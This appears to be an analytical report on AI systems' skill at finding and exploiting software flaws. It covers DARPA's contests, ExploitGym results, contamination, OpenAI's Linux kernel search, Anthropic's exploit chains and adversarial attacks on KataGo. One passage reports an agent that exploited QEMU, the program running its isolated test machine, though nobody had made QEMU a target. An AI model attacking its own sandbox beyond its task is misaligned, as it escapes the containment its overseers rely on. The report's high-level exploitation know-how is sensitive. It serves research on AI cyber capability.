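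Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, describes how the winner, Mayhem, combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. Suppose the thumbnail program reads captions only in files that contain a particular eight-digit code. A fuzzer could run for days without guessing the code. Symbolic execution treats the file's contents as unknowns, works out the conditions they must meet for the program to read the caption, and solves for contents that meet them. Fuzzing triggered 67% of the flaws Mayhem found, but often only after symbolic execution had reached a promising part of the program. Mayhem also wrote its own exploits and patches, and decided which patches were worth the loss of speed.

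Mayhem then played against 14 human teams at DEF CON and came last with 72,047 points. The team just above it had 73,368 and the winners, PPP, had 113,555. Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. At one point PPP's members suspected that a line of code was vulnerable but couldn't work out how to exploit it, and Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second.

Mayhem's last place shows that the best people were still better than the best machine, even on software simple enough for a machine to model completely. It does not show that Mayhem's skill failed to carry over to real software, because the human contest also ran on DECREE that year, which if anything favoured Mayhem.

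The contest did not test learning either. People programmed Mayhem's methods, and according to Brumley it looked only for the kinds of flaw they had programmed it to find. *The Only Winning Move* (fuzyll, 2016) reports that Mayhem was taking too long to receive data and so did nothing for about the last 30 rounds, roughly a third of the contest, yet it still won. Mike Walker, who ran the programme for DARPA (2016), fairly claimed "clear proof of principle" that defence at machine speed is possible.

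Brumley's group got better evidence of transfer by running Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a widely used version of Linux. Mayhem found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 exploits that opened a command line on the machine, at about $21 each. Automated methods could therefore attack some real software before language models were any good at it, although fewer than 2% of the bugs led to such an exploit.

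### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, asked autonomous systems to find and patch flaws in real open-source software with the help of language models. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, contrasts this with the "contrived computer architecture" of the 2016 contest. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the August 2025 final in detail. Seven systems ran without human help for about 143 hours on projects such as curl, which transfers files over the internet, and Wireshark, which inspects network traffic. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

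The organisers had planted 63 flaws in these projects. They wrote most of them by hand, basing them on old flaws, so that the language models could not have read about the new ones. The projects also contained flaws that nobody had planted. The table lists the two kinds separately, with figures from DARPA (2024) for the semifinal and from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) for both rounds.

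| | Planted flaws | Genuine flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the 2024 semifinal | 22 (37%) | 1 |
| Patched in the 2024 semifinal | 15 (25%) | not given |
| Found in the 2025 final | 54 of 63 (86%) | 18 |
| Patched in the 2025 final | 43 of 63 (68%) | 11 |

The systems patched 43 of the 63 planted flaws (68%), or 80% of the 54 they found. DARPA first announced that there were 70 planted flaws, and later corrected this to 63. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) reports that 77% were patched, but that figure is the 54 flaws found divided by the original 70. For genuine flaws, Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 found and 12 patched.

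DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task, but the cost per flaw found was much higher. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, the seven teams together spent about $355,000, or roughly $6,600 for each planted flaw that at least one of them found. Much of that money went to several teams finding the same flaws. The winner, Team Atlanta, spent about $103,000 and had 43 inputs accepted as proof of a flaw, or about $2,400 each, including patching.

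Success on planted flaws was only loosely related to success on genuine ones. Teams found more of both in the final than in the semifinal, but they also had another year to work and large budgets of their own. In the final, every team found at least one genuine flaw, including Lacrosse, whose main server ran out of memory and which proved only one planted flaw. Nobody can calculate what share of the genuine flaws the systems found, because nobody knows how many there were.

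Finding planted flaws is probably a different skill from finding genuine ones. In a later laboratory test by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The organisers drew the projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, so a genuine flaw that remains in one has usually survived a lot of fuzzing already, whereas a planted one is new. The systems found 22 planted flaws that fuzzing missed, but 15 of these were in tasks where the system was given a recent change to the code and told to look there. A few planted flaws were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", a label no genuine flaw would have.

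Systems in the final also ran into problems that had little to do with security skill. Wireshark has 4.9 million lines of code, and building all of its test programs took about a terabyte of disk space. This probably crashed the systems that finished second and third, since both stopped scoring around then. One flaw crashed its program only on the second run, so systems that checked each input once threw away correct answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability explains most of the difference in scores. An agent that practised only on small, tidy programs would have no reason to learn to manage disk space or repeat its checks.

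Like the previous contest, this one provides little evidence about training, because only one team used a language model it had trained further. The rest wrote programs around existing commercial models.

### ExploitGym

ExploitGym, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, avoids the problem of planted flaws by using only genuine ones. It grew partly out of CyberGym, a 2025 test with 1,507 tasks based on past flaws, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026). Wang and colleagues made the tasks as follows:

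1. They collected past flaws from public databases and bug reports, and rebuilt each program as it was before the patch.
2. They obtained an input that triggers each flaw. Many inputs came from fuzzers or from tests that developers had added with the patch. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote others, which the researchers checked by hand.
3. Where someone had already published a full exploit for a Linux kernel flaw, they cut it down until it only triggered the flaw.
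4. They removed shortcuts to the flag, such as V8's built-in commands for reading files, and left out programs that let any user run commands anyway.

This produced 898 tasks. The two best models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved 17% and 13% of them with standard mitigations off and one two-hour attempt per task. Wang and colleagues then switched the mitigations on and had each model retry the tasks it had solved.

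| Target | Tasks | Mythos Preview, mitigations off | Mythos Preview, mitigations on | GPT-5.5, mitigations off | GPT-5.5, mitigations on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| All | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

With mitigations on, Mythos Preview lost 71% of its successes and GPT-5.5 lost 82%. Of the five other models, only GPT-5.4 still solved anything, and its total fell from 54 to 3. The agents that succeeded mostly used known ways around the mitigations.

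The mitigations probably had a somewhat smaller effect than these falls suggest, because an agent that solves a task once may fail the next time even if nothing has changed. If Mythos Preview had a 70% chance of repeating each success, it would have reproduced about 110 of its 157 exploits with the mitigations still off, and the mitigations would explain only the fall from 110 to 45. A fairer comparison would repeat the same tasks in both conditions. The figures with mitigations on may also be too low, because the models were not retested on tasks they had failed before.

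The time limit also understates what some models can do. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. Across all models and both time limits, the agents together solved 239 of the 898 tasks.

Later models have done much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber in November. These scores may not be strictly comparable with the two-hour results, since OpenAI gives each model's best score at any level of effort. The six-point difference between Astra and GPT-6 Cyber gives a first indication of how much OpenAI's extra security training added, but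 some of it could come from different settings or fewer refusals.

ExploitGym's tasks are still easier than attacking a complete system. Its V8 tasks run the JavaScript engine by itself, without the browser's outer sandbox, and the agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw. The 2026 campaigns against browsers and the Linux kernel required finding the flaws first.

### A harder task or a skill that did not transfer

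When an agent does worse on a new kind of target, its skill may not have transferred, or the target may be harder for everyone. More varied practice should help with the first problem, while the second may need a more capable model.

Success rates in ExploitGym fall when mitigations are on, mostly because the task gets harder. The program, the flaw and the model stay the same, but the exploit needs more steps. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also varies difficulty, by giving an agent more or less information about a flaw in the same real system. Experts can also predict difficulty beforehand, as they did for Irregular's 226 challenges on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group.

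Mythos Preview solved about 21% of the tasks on ordinary programs and 6% of those on the Linux kernel, while GPT-5.5 solved about 14% and 11%. Difficulty alone does not explain these results, because if the kernel were just harder for both models, Mythos Preview should still have done better there. GPT-5.5 may have had more relevant practice or knowledge, although the difference on the kernel is only ten tasks and the two models used different agent programs and instructions.

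Separating the two explanations properly requires control over the training. Researchers could take three copies of one model and give them equal amounts of practice, the first on flaws in image-processing libraries, the second on flaws in the Linux kernel and the third on ordinary programming. All three would then attempt new kernel tasks. If K stands for the success rate on those tasks, the share of the benefit that carries over is

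T = (K after image practice − K after programming practice) / (K after kernel practice − K after programming practice)

T is close to 1 if practice on image libraries is as good as practice on the kernel itself, and close to 0 if it is no better than ordinary programming. The difficulty of the kernel largely cancels out, because every number in the formula comes from the same test.

Suppose the copy that practised on image libraries solves 50% of new image tasks but only 14% of kernel tasks, while the copy that practised on the kernel solves 30% of kernel tasks. Of the 36 points the first copy loses, 20 arise because the kernel is a harder target and 16 because its practice did not carry over. If the programming copy solves 10% of kernel tasks, T is (14 − 10)/(30 − 10), or 0.2. The researchers should also swap the two families, since skill might transfer from the kernel to image libraries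 but not the other way. They should keep related projects together, because two image libraries that share code may share a flaw.

Published experiments lack at least one of these copies. CyberForge's training on C and C++ projects barely helped one model with other programming languages, but no copy of that model practised on those languages, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model could have improved in them.

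Results from a Chinese company's security model come closer to testing transfer to ExploitGym itself. 机器之心's *国产安全大模型的最强扫地僧！跨越从发现到利用漏洞的天堑* (2026) reports that MopMonk-DS-1.0-Preview, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained for security, solved 211 tasks, nearly 60% more than the original model. This large gain suggests that security training still helps a fairly strong model. But the article is promotional and doesn't say what the model practised on. If the training included flaws from the same open-source projects, the result would show much less about unfamiliar software.

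### Flaws the model has read about

A model may also succeed on a real flaw because the solution, or something close to it, was in its training data. Researchers call such a test contaminated. Tests that use real flaws are especially prone to this because developers discuss the flaws publicly after patching them.

An old bug report in a model's training data would help little in ExploitGym, which describes the flaw to the agent anyway, but a finished exploit would help a great deal. The kernel tasks taken from kernelCTF, a Google programme that publishes exploits with detailed explanations, are therefore more exposed than most. Wang and colleagues note that complete solutions to the other tasks are not widely available. They also blocked most internet access, which stops an agent from looking up an exploit but doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Memorisation can't explain every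 success, because the V8 flaw that GPT-5.4 exploited from five lines of JavaScript first appeared in a report in October 2025, after the model's training data ended.

OpenAI checked for contamination by building a new version of ExploitBench from flaws dating from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original test and 39.0% on the new one, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Astra was about seven times as likely as Sol to succeed on the recent flaws, so the original test greatly understated the difference between them.

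Contamination is the obvious explanation for these falls, but the recent flaws may also be harder to exploit. OpenAI describes the new results as rates of full code execution, so the scoring could matter too if the original score gives credit for partial progress. A model whose training ended before any of the flaws became public would help to separate these effects. It has read about neither the old flaws nor the new ones, so any difference between its two scores must come from the tests. Subtracting that difference gives a rough estimate of the effect of memory:

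memory effect = (old score − new score for the later model) − (old score − new score for the earlier model)

If the later model scores 80% on old flaws and 30% on new ones, its gap is 50 points. If the earlier model scores 40% and 25%, its gap is 15 points, so memory accounts for about 35 points of the later model's gap. The estimate assumes that harder flaws lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which is only roughly true. Outside researchers could try this with freely downloadable models if the developers say when the training data ended.

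Any public test needs to be replaced regularly. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes the statement in Stanford's AI Index that evaluations meant to last for years "are saturated in months". High scores on a saturated test are weak evidence of how a model will perform on new software, whether they come from memorisation or real progress. Tests on recent flaws can also reveal new flaws that no model could have memorised. GPT-6 Astra found and used two zero-days while attempting OpenAI's new version of ExploitBench.

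## Whether AI systems find attacks that are new

The two zero-days that GPT-6 Astra found during OpenAI's tests were new to the software's maintainers, but they may have been familiar kinds of mistakes rather than anything like AlphaGo's move 37.

### Four degrees of novelty

A new attack can exploit anything from a familiar mistake in an unexpected place to a kind of flaw nobody had imagined.

| Degree of novelty | What is new | Example |
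|---|---|---|
| New instance | The place where a known kind of flaw occurs | The missing length check in the museum's thumbnail program |
| New combination | The way known steps fit together | Using one flaw to learn a program's memory layout and another to leave its sandbox, where nobody had joined the two before |
| New technique | A way around a mitigation | Chaining together pieces of the target's own code, after computers began refusing to run data as code |
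| New class | The kind of flaw itself | Spectre, which exploits a processor's discarded guesses |

The objection that real exploitation is too open-ended applies mainly to new techniques and new classes of vulnerability. Fuzzers already find new instances of known classes without learning anything about security. New combinations are harder to find because there are so many possible sequences of steps. But each step is of a familiar type, and a verifier can confirm that the whole sequence works, so practice on known steps might be enough.

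To invent a technique, an agent has to notice that a mitigation relies on an assumption that can fail. Finding a new class of attack is harder, because the agent has to see that something everyone considers harmless can do damage.

The boundaries depend on how finely one sorts flaws. One useful test for a new class is whether the usual precautions would have prevented it. A correct length check prevents the museum's flaw in any program, but it does not prevent Spectre. Novelty has little to do with danger, since an old mistake in a program on a billion phones can do more harm than a new technique that works only on one rarely used model of printer.

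### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

In November 2026 OpenAI published the results of a search that produced enough exploits to estimate roughly how common each degree of novelty is. It searched the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices for every other program. OpenAI was looking for privilege escalation flaws, which let someone who can already run ordinary programs on a machine take full control of it. An intruder who had taken over the museum's thumbnail program could use one to take over the whole server.

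Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, and OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) outline the stages:

1. Scout agents chose the code most worth examining, about 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the total.
2. Analyst agents read that code and listed suspected flaws.
3. Triage agents tried to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated virtual machine, which weeded out false alarms.
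4. Exploit agents tried to turn the confirmed flaws into working exploits on typical Linux systems with several mitigations switched on.
5. Other agents wrote patches, and people checked every exploit and patch.

The agents reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and gained full control of the machine through 948 of them. Another group of 291 exploits leaked information. According to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, a single run validated the 948 privilege-escalation flaws and generated patches for them, at an API cost (the price of using the model) of $1.2 million. The cost per finding was therefore

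$1,200,000 / 948 ≈ $1,270

Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, gives roughly $1,280, because the total was slightly above $1.2 million.

Hacking contests pay people $20,000 to $70,000 for a comparable exploit, according to OpenNET. The comparison somewhat favours the AI system, because a prize can exceed what the exploit cost to develop, and the $1.2 million excludes the work of building the pipeline and checking its results. Even if a person spent eight hours on every finding at $100 an hour, though, the cost per finding would rise only to about $2,100, roughly a tenth of the smallest prize.

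Results depended heavily on the model. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that, with the same software directing the agents, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws and GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948. Sol therefore missed at least 782 flaws that a model released a few months later could exploit. A stronger model may likewise exploit many flaws that GPT-6 Cyber did not.

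Most of these flaws are probably new instances of known types, which are common in C, the language of most of the kernel. Anyone can download the code, and human reviewers may have missed the flaws largely because there is so much of it. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 14,000 hours, or about seven working years, to review just the code that the scout agents selected.

Some of the 948 flaws that OpenAI's model found in the Linux kernel may not have been zero-days. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that a third of them were being publicly discussed. If those discussions began before OpenAI's search, about 630 of the flaws were new to the maintainers. But OpenAI's own reports may have started some of the discussions, in which case more of them were new.

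Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. The model showed that 30 known flaws were more serious than people had thought. Mozilla's ratings are an outside judgement of how much damage the flaws could do, not of how unusual they are.

### Ten new techniques

OpenAI also counts at least ten of the agents' techniques as previously unknown, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). OpenNET describes them as ways of exploiting the kernel and bypassing its protections. The bypasses are more novel than Heelan's QuickJS exploits from January, which relied on known gaps in the mitigations.

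"Previously unknown" has to mean unknown to the public and to OpenAI's researchers. Intelligence services and companies that sell exploits keep their best techniques secret, so a human expert may already have used some of the ten. When Linux maintainers accept a patch, they confirm that the flaw was real, but they don't need to judge whether the exploit contained an original idea.

New techniques also seem to have been rare. The run produced ten of them and 948 exploits, so most exploits probably used known methods, although one technique can serve in many exploits. The run cost at most about $120,000 per new technique, and that figure includes the cost of the exploits. A rate this low is roughly what sceptics should expect if they are right that practice in simulation can't teach invention. But they can no longer claim that AI agents only repeat published methods.

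OpenNET reports that some of OpenAI's exploits were strong enough to work on the hardened Linux system used in Google's kernelCTF programme, which exposes fewer parts of the kernel to attack. Of these, 21 escalated privileges and 25 leaked information. Contestants had demonstrated 26 privilege-escalation exploits on the same system in the whole of 2026. One automated run therefore produced nearly as many as a year of a contest that attracts specialists, some of whom may have used AI themselves.

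The run can look less impressive if only the 21 exploits count. They are about 2% of the 948, and each would have cost about $58,000, which is within the range of the contest prizes. That calculation is a little unfair, because OpenAI searched the kernel in general, not just the parts that Google's system exposes.

One agent found a bug outside the kernel, OpenNET reports. Its attempts to exploit a kernel flaw kept ending in a crash, and it worked out that the cause was a bug in QEMU, the program that ran the isolated test machine. It included the bug in its report, and at the next stage an agent built an exploit for QEMU as well. Nobody had made QEMU a target, so the agents were not limited to the exercise they had been set.

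### Anthropic's five attack chains

A week earlier, Anthropic had published five attacks on much better-known software in *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), which describes several months of work with an unreleased research model. Each attack is called a chain, meaning a series of steps that ends in serious damage. All five took place in a laboratory, and Anthropic reported the flaws to the companies and developers responsible before publishing. The table is based on The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026).

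| Target | What the attack achieved | What the attacker needed | When the fix came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Ran code on the computer, outside the browser's sandbox | One visit to a malicious web page | 20 October 2026 |
| Safari | Read the user's data from other websites, such as email or a bank account | One visit to a malicious web page | 29 June 2026 |
| Android | Copied photographs and other data from a locked phone | The phone itself | No public date |
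| Windows | Crashed a server and kept it from recovering | A server with a particular web feature switched on | April 2026 |
| Linux | Took full control of a server over the network, without a password | A server with a particular network feature switched on | 15 October 2026 |

The Chrome attack is the clearest example of a new combination. It used four separate flaws, each of which let the attacker reach the next. In the demonstration, loading a web page opened the Calculator program on an ordinary Mac within seconds. An attacker who can do that can usually run other programs too. Anthropic says that only a few specialist teams could previously find several flaws and combine them into a working exploit like this.

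The Windows and Linux attacks look more like new instances, since The Hacker News lists only one vulnerability record for each. The Linux attack may still be the most dangerous of the five, because it requires no password and no action by the victim. The public descriptions of the Safari and Android attacks show what the attacks achieved more clearly than how original they were.

AI systems could already combine flaws before October. Earlier in the year, according to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had written a browser exploit that joined four vulnerabilities and escaped the sandboxes of both the browser and the operating system. Cheng and colleagues wrote in May that they were most concerned, in their internal tests, by the model's ability to turn flaws into building blocks and assemble them into a complete attack.

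The internet company Cloudflare saw the same thing when it tested Mythos Preview on more than 50 internal and open-source collections of code. It found that the model could combine minor flaws into more serious exploits. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic model can chain bugs into exploits, Cloudflare*, reports that Cloudflare thought this set the model apart from others. This outside assessment is useful because Cloudflare's engineers knew the code and could see what the combinations added.

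Combinations become easier to find as the stock of flaws grows. Anthropic reported 62 flaws in Chrome that Google rated critical or high and fixed, and 13 of them allowed an escape from the sandbox. If each of the other 49 could begin an attack and each escape could finish it, the number of possible pairs would be

49 × 13 = 637

Many of those pairs would not work together in practice, but a system that finds twice as many flaws of each type has four times as many pairs to try. Companies that rate each flaw separately and postpone fixing the minor ones may be leaving flaws that an attacker could combine into a serious exploit.

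Anthropic concludes that the model can build sophisticated, multi-step exploits for closed-source software as well as open-source software. Its earlier tests of Mythos Preview gave the model a program's source code, which Microsoft does not publish for Windows. An attacker can still buy a copy of Windows and practise on it offline, although its code is harder to read.

### How much people helped

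Anthropic says that the five chains needed only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement". The Hacker News notes that the company does not say what people did at each step. Google's release notes credit some of the Chrome fixes to "Xinyang Ge of Anthropic, assisted by Claude". Such credits don't establish who did what, and a company may prefer to thank a person rather than a model.

The missing breakdown matters for judging novelty because initial prompting can include more or less of the plan. If a person tells the model to look for a flaw in one component that would let it escape from another, the person has supplied much of the plan, even if the model does all the technical work. If the person had asked only for a way to run code on a Mac through Chrome, combining the flaws would have been the model's own idea.

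OpenAI's kernel search gave people less opportunity for this kind of help, because agents passed the work from stage to stage and a person could hardly have designed 948 exploits one by one. People still designed the pipeline, chose the kernel as the target and checked the results. Human specialists follow the same general plan of finding suspicious code, confirming the flaw and then building an exploit.

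### Whether AI has found a new class of vulnerability

There is no well-documented case so far of an AI system discovering a new class of software vulnerability. Two discoveries come fairly close.

The first is Copy Fail, a Linux flaw made public on 29 April 2026. Researchers found it in about an hour with Xint Code, an AI security tool, according to daily.dev. It let an ordinary user take full control of every major version of Linux. Techzine reports that Copy Fail led to the discovery of Dirty Frag, a related attack that combined two vulnerabilities, and that another variant, Fragnesia, soon followed. However, daily.dev places both Copy Fail and Dirty Frag in the same class as Dirty Pipe, a flaw from 2022, so Copy Fail was a new instance of a known class.

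The other is the hardware experiment by Tol and colleagues, whose agent found leaks on Intel processors that they counted as eight new classes. These could count as new if flaws are sorted by their exact mechanism inside the chip, but all eight belong to the same family as Spectre.

The lack of a clear case is weak evidence that AI can't find a new class, because people rarely find one either. Suppose that all human experts together discover an important new class once every two years on average, and that AI systems have been discovering them at the same rate since Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. In eight months they would have found an average of one third of a class. If discoveries come at random, the chance of finding none would be

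e^(−1/3) ≈ 72%

Even an AI as inventive as the whole security profession would then probably not have found a new attack yet. The chance of such an AI going six years without finding one would be only about 5%, so a gap that long would be much stronger evidence that AI is less inventive than the profession.

Recognising a new kind of attack also takes time, because an unusual flaw often looks like a one-off until somebody finds similar ones elsewhere and names them. One of OpenAI's 1,724 vulnerabilities might be the first of a new class, but somebody would have to notice how it differs from the others.

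### How human experts compare

Human experts rarely invent anything on the scale of Spectre. Most exploit development reuses known methods, as Bratus et al. and Ptacek have pointed out. Most professional hackers never invent a new class of attack, so it would be odd to require an AI system to do so before calling it an expert hacker.

Even finding new instances is hard for people. Nicholas Carlini used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to find several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel, one of which had been there for 23 years. "I have never found one of these in my life before," Carlini told a security conference, adding that with language models he now had "a bunch", according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*. Carlini works for Anthropic, but he is also an experienced security researcher comparing the model with his own record.

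The age of that flaw doesn't show that it was beyond human understanding. Thousands of people could have read the code, but perhaps very few read that part with an attack in mind. The same goes for the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. An AI system that reads everything with equal attention can find what people overlooked without reasoning any better than they do.

These results meet the lowest standard for superhuman hacking, which is doing the work faster and more cheaply than experts. No team of people has found and exploited 948 kernel flaws in one search at around $1,280 per flaw. Anthropic also reports that people without security expertise can use Mythos Preview to find and exploit sophisticated vulnerabilities.

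It is less clear that AI is better than the best expert on a given target. The model's 21 working exploits against Google's hardened system nearly match the number of contest entries in a year, which is strong evidence that it performs at the level of specialists. But the comparison is not fair, because the two sides had different budgets and deadlines, and contestants had no reason to exploit as many flaws as possible.

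The evidence is weakest for attacks that no expert would have thought of. The ten new techniques are the best candidates and should be tested directly. OpenAI could give the same flaws and mitigations to experts who have not seen the techniques, and count how many they reinvent. If several experts found most of them within weeks, the model would have been faster than people but not more imaginative. If nobody found a particular technique and the experts were surprised when shown it, it could fairly be compared to AlphaGo's move 37.

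A result like that would still not show that self-play had taught the model anything, because OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Cyber doesn't establish whether its training included self-play. The rise from 166 exploits to 948 doesn't isolate the effect of practice either, because GPT-6 Cyber was built on a newer general model and also had additional security training.

Tol and colleagues' hardware experiment is better evidence that practice can lead to discoveries, because their small network was not trained on any security research and had to learn from rewards. But it learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, on processors that didn't change and without an opponent.

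## Whether self-play produces reliable defence

Practice can make an agent good at finding attacks without making it good at withstanding them. An attacker can succeed with a single discovery, while a defender has to cope with whatever an opponent tries, including attacks it never met in training. The best evidence comes from Go, where programs trained by self-play outplay every professional but have still lost to an amateur.

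### Strength and exploitability

Game theorists measure a player's weakness by its exploitability, which is how much an opponent could gain by choosing the best possible reply to the player's strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game,

exploitability(σ) = max_π U(π, σ) − V

where σ is the player's strategy, π is any strategy the opponent might choose, U(π, σ) is the opponent's average score, and V is what the opponent would score if both sides played perfectly.

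In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, V is 0. Someone who picks each shape at random a third of the time has an exploitability of 0, because no strategy beats that on average. If someone plays rock half the time and the other shapes a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum.

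A player can have a good record and still be highly exploitable. In a tournament where 80% of the opponents always play scissors and the rest always play rock, a player that always plays rock wins 80% of its games and never loses, but an opponent that always played paper would beat it every time.

Naive self-play can cycle in rock-paper-scissors. If the current version always plays rock, the next learns to always play paper, the one after that scissors, and the one after that rock again. Each version beats its predecessor every time, so training appears to be going well, but the program never becomes less exploitable. Training against all earlier versions fixes this, because the mixture of past choices gradually approaches a third of each shape. Brown's point that self-play converges on an equilibrium holds for idealised methods like this one, which real training only approximates.

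### The attacks on KataGo

Some researchers expected such circles to disappear from real games as players became stronger. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, which learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. (This is Tony Wang's team, not the one behind ExploitGym.) Go has too many positions for anyone to calculate KataGo's exploitability exactly, but any opponent that beats it sets a lower limit. The team trained such an opponent, called the adversary, as follows:

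1. The adversary starts with random parameters and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo, which does not learn.
2. When it looks ahead, it uses its own network to choose its own moves and KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It cannot see KataGo's parameters.
3. Training uses only the adversary's moves, so that it learns to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. Once the adversary wins often enough, it faces a later version of KataGo or one that searches further ahead.

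The first adversary was trained with only 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It secured one corner, left a few stray stones in KataGo's territory and passed. KataGo then passed too, ending the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor scoring rules, KataGo got no points for the empty territory around the stray stones, although human players would have given it the win. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

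A new adversary trained against the patched program found a much more serious weakness. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. When KataGo examined 4,096 continuations per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million continuations, which take over an hour per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

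If both sides take each colour equally often, perfect play gives each an average score of zero. The attacker's 97.3% win rate therefore means that KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.973 − 0.027, or about 0.95. Someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors has an exploitability of 1, so KataGo was almost as exploitable, despite being one of the best Go players in the world.

Yet the adversary plays Go badly. It beats KataGo, which beats human amateurs, but amateurs beat the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors.

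Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the research team, learned the ring strategy by studying the adversary's games. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play. Pelrine also won after giving a KataGo program a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone.

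Two other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Gleave and colleagues note that the best human players would struggle to win even 1%.

### Why the defences failed

KataGo's developers set a small share of its practice games to start from positions that contained such rings. The original adversary almost stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of its games against the improved program, still by capturing rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others.

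| Defence | Games lost to the original adversary | Games lost to newer adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | Almost none | 65% for the December 2023 version of KataGo, 56% for the May 2024 version with more search |
| Nine rounds of training an adversary and then retraining KataGo | A few per cent at most | 42% to the last adversary in the series, even with 65,536 continuations per move |
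| A different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. But KataGo's defences hardly generalised. It learned to handle the rings it had seen, then lost to rings of a slightly different size or with different stones inside, though a human would find these no harder to deal with. One adversary also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones.

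The nine rounds provided some protection. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program, won 81% of games when that program examined 512 continuations per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspected that its convolutional architecture caused the weakness. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, so it might learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that rule might fail for large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by building a Go program around a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. The program played at the level of top professionals but had the same weakness, so convolution can't be the whole explanation, although a much deeper transformer might still do better.

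Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself rarely sees positions that neither copy would create. If neither side ever attacks a ring, neither learns that rings are vulnerable. This is an argument by elimination, because all the programs the researchers tested had learned by self-play. An equally strong program trained another way might have the same weakness, in which case the cause would be neural networks in general. Architecture and training could also both contribute, if the network has difficulty learning that rings are vulnerable and self-play gives it few chances to do so.

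### One flaw or all of them

Gaps like KataGo's are worse for a defender than for an attacker. A hacking agent can overlook some flaws and still succeed, because it needs only one that works, while any flaw a defending agent overlooks remains for someone else to find.

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that defenders will lose a race to find bugs. It cites Mozilla, which used Mythos and other models to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. An attacker might need just one that Mozilla missed. Galois develops tools for proving software correct, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

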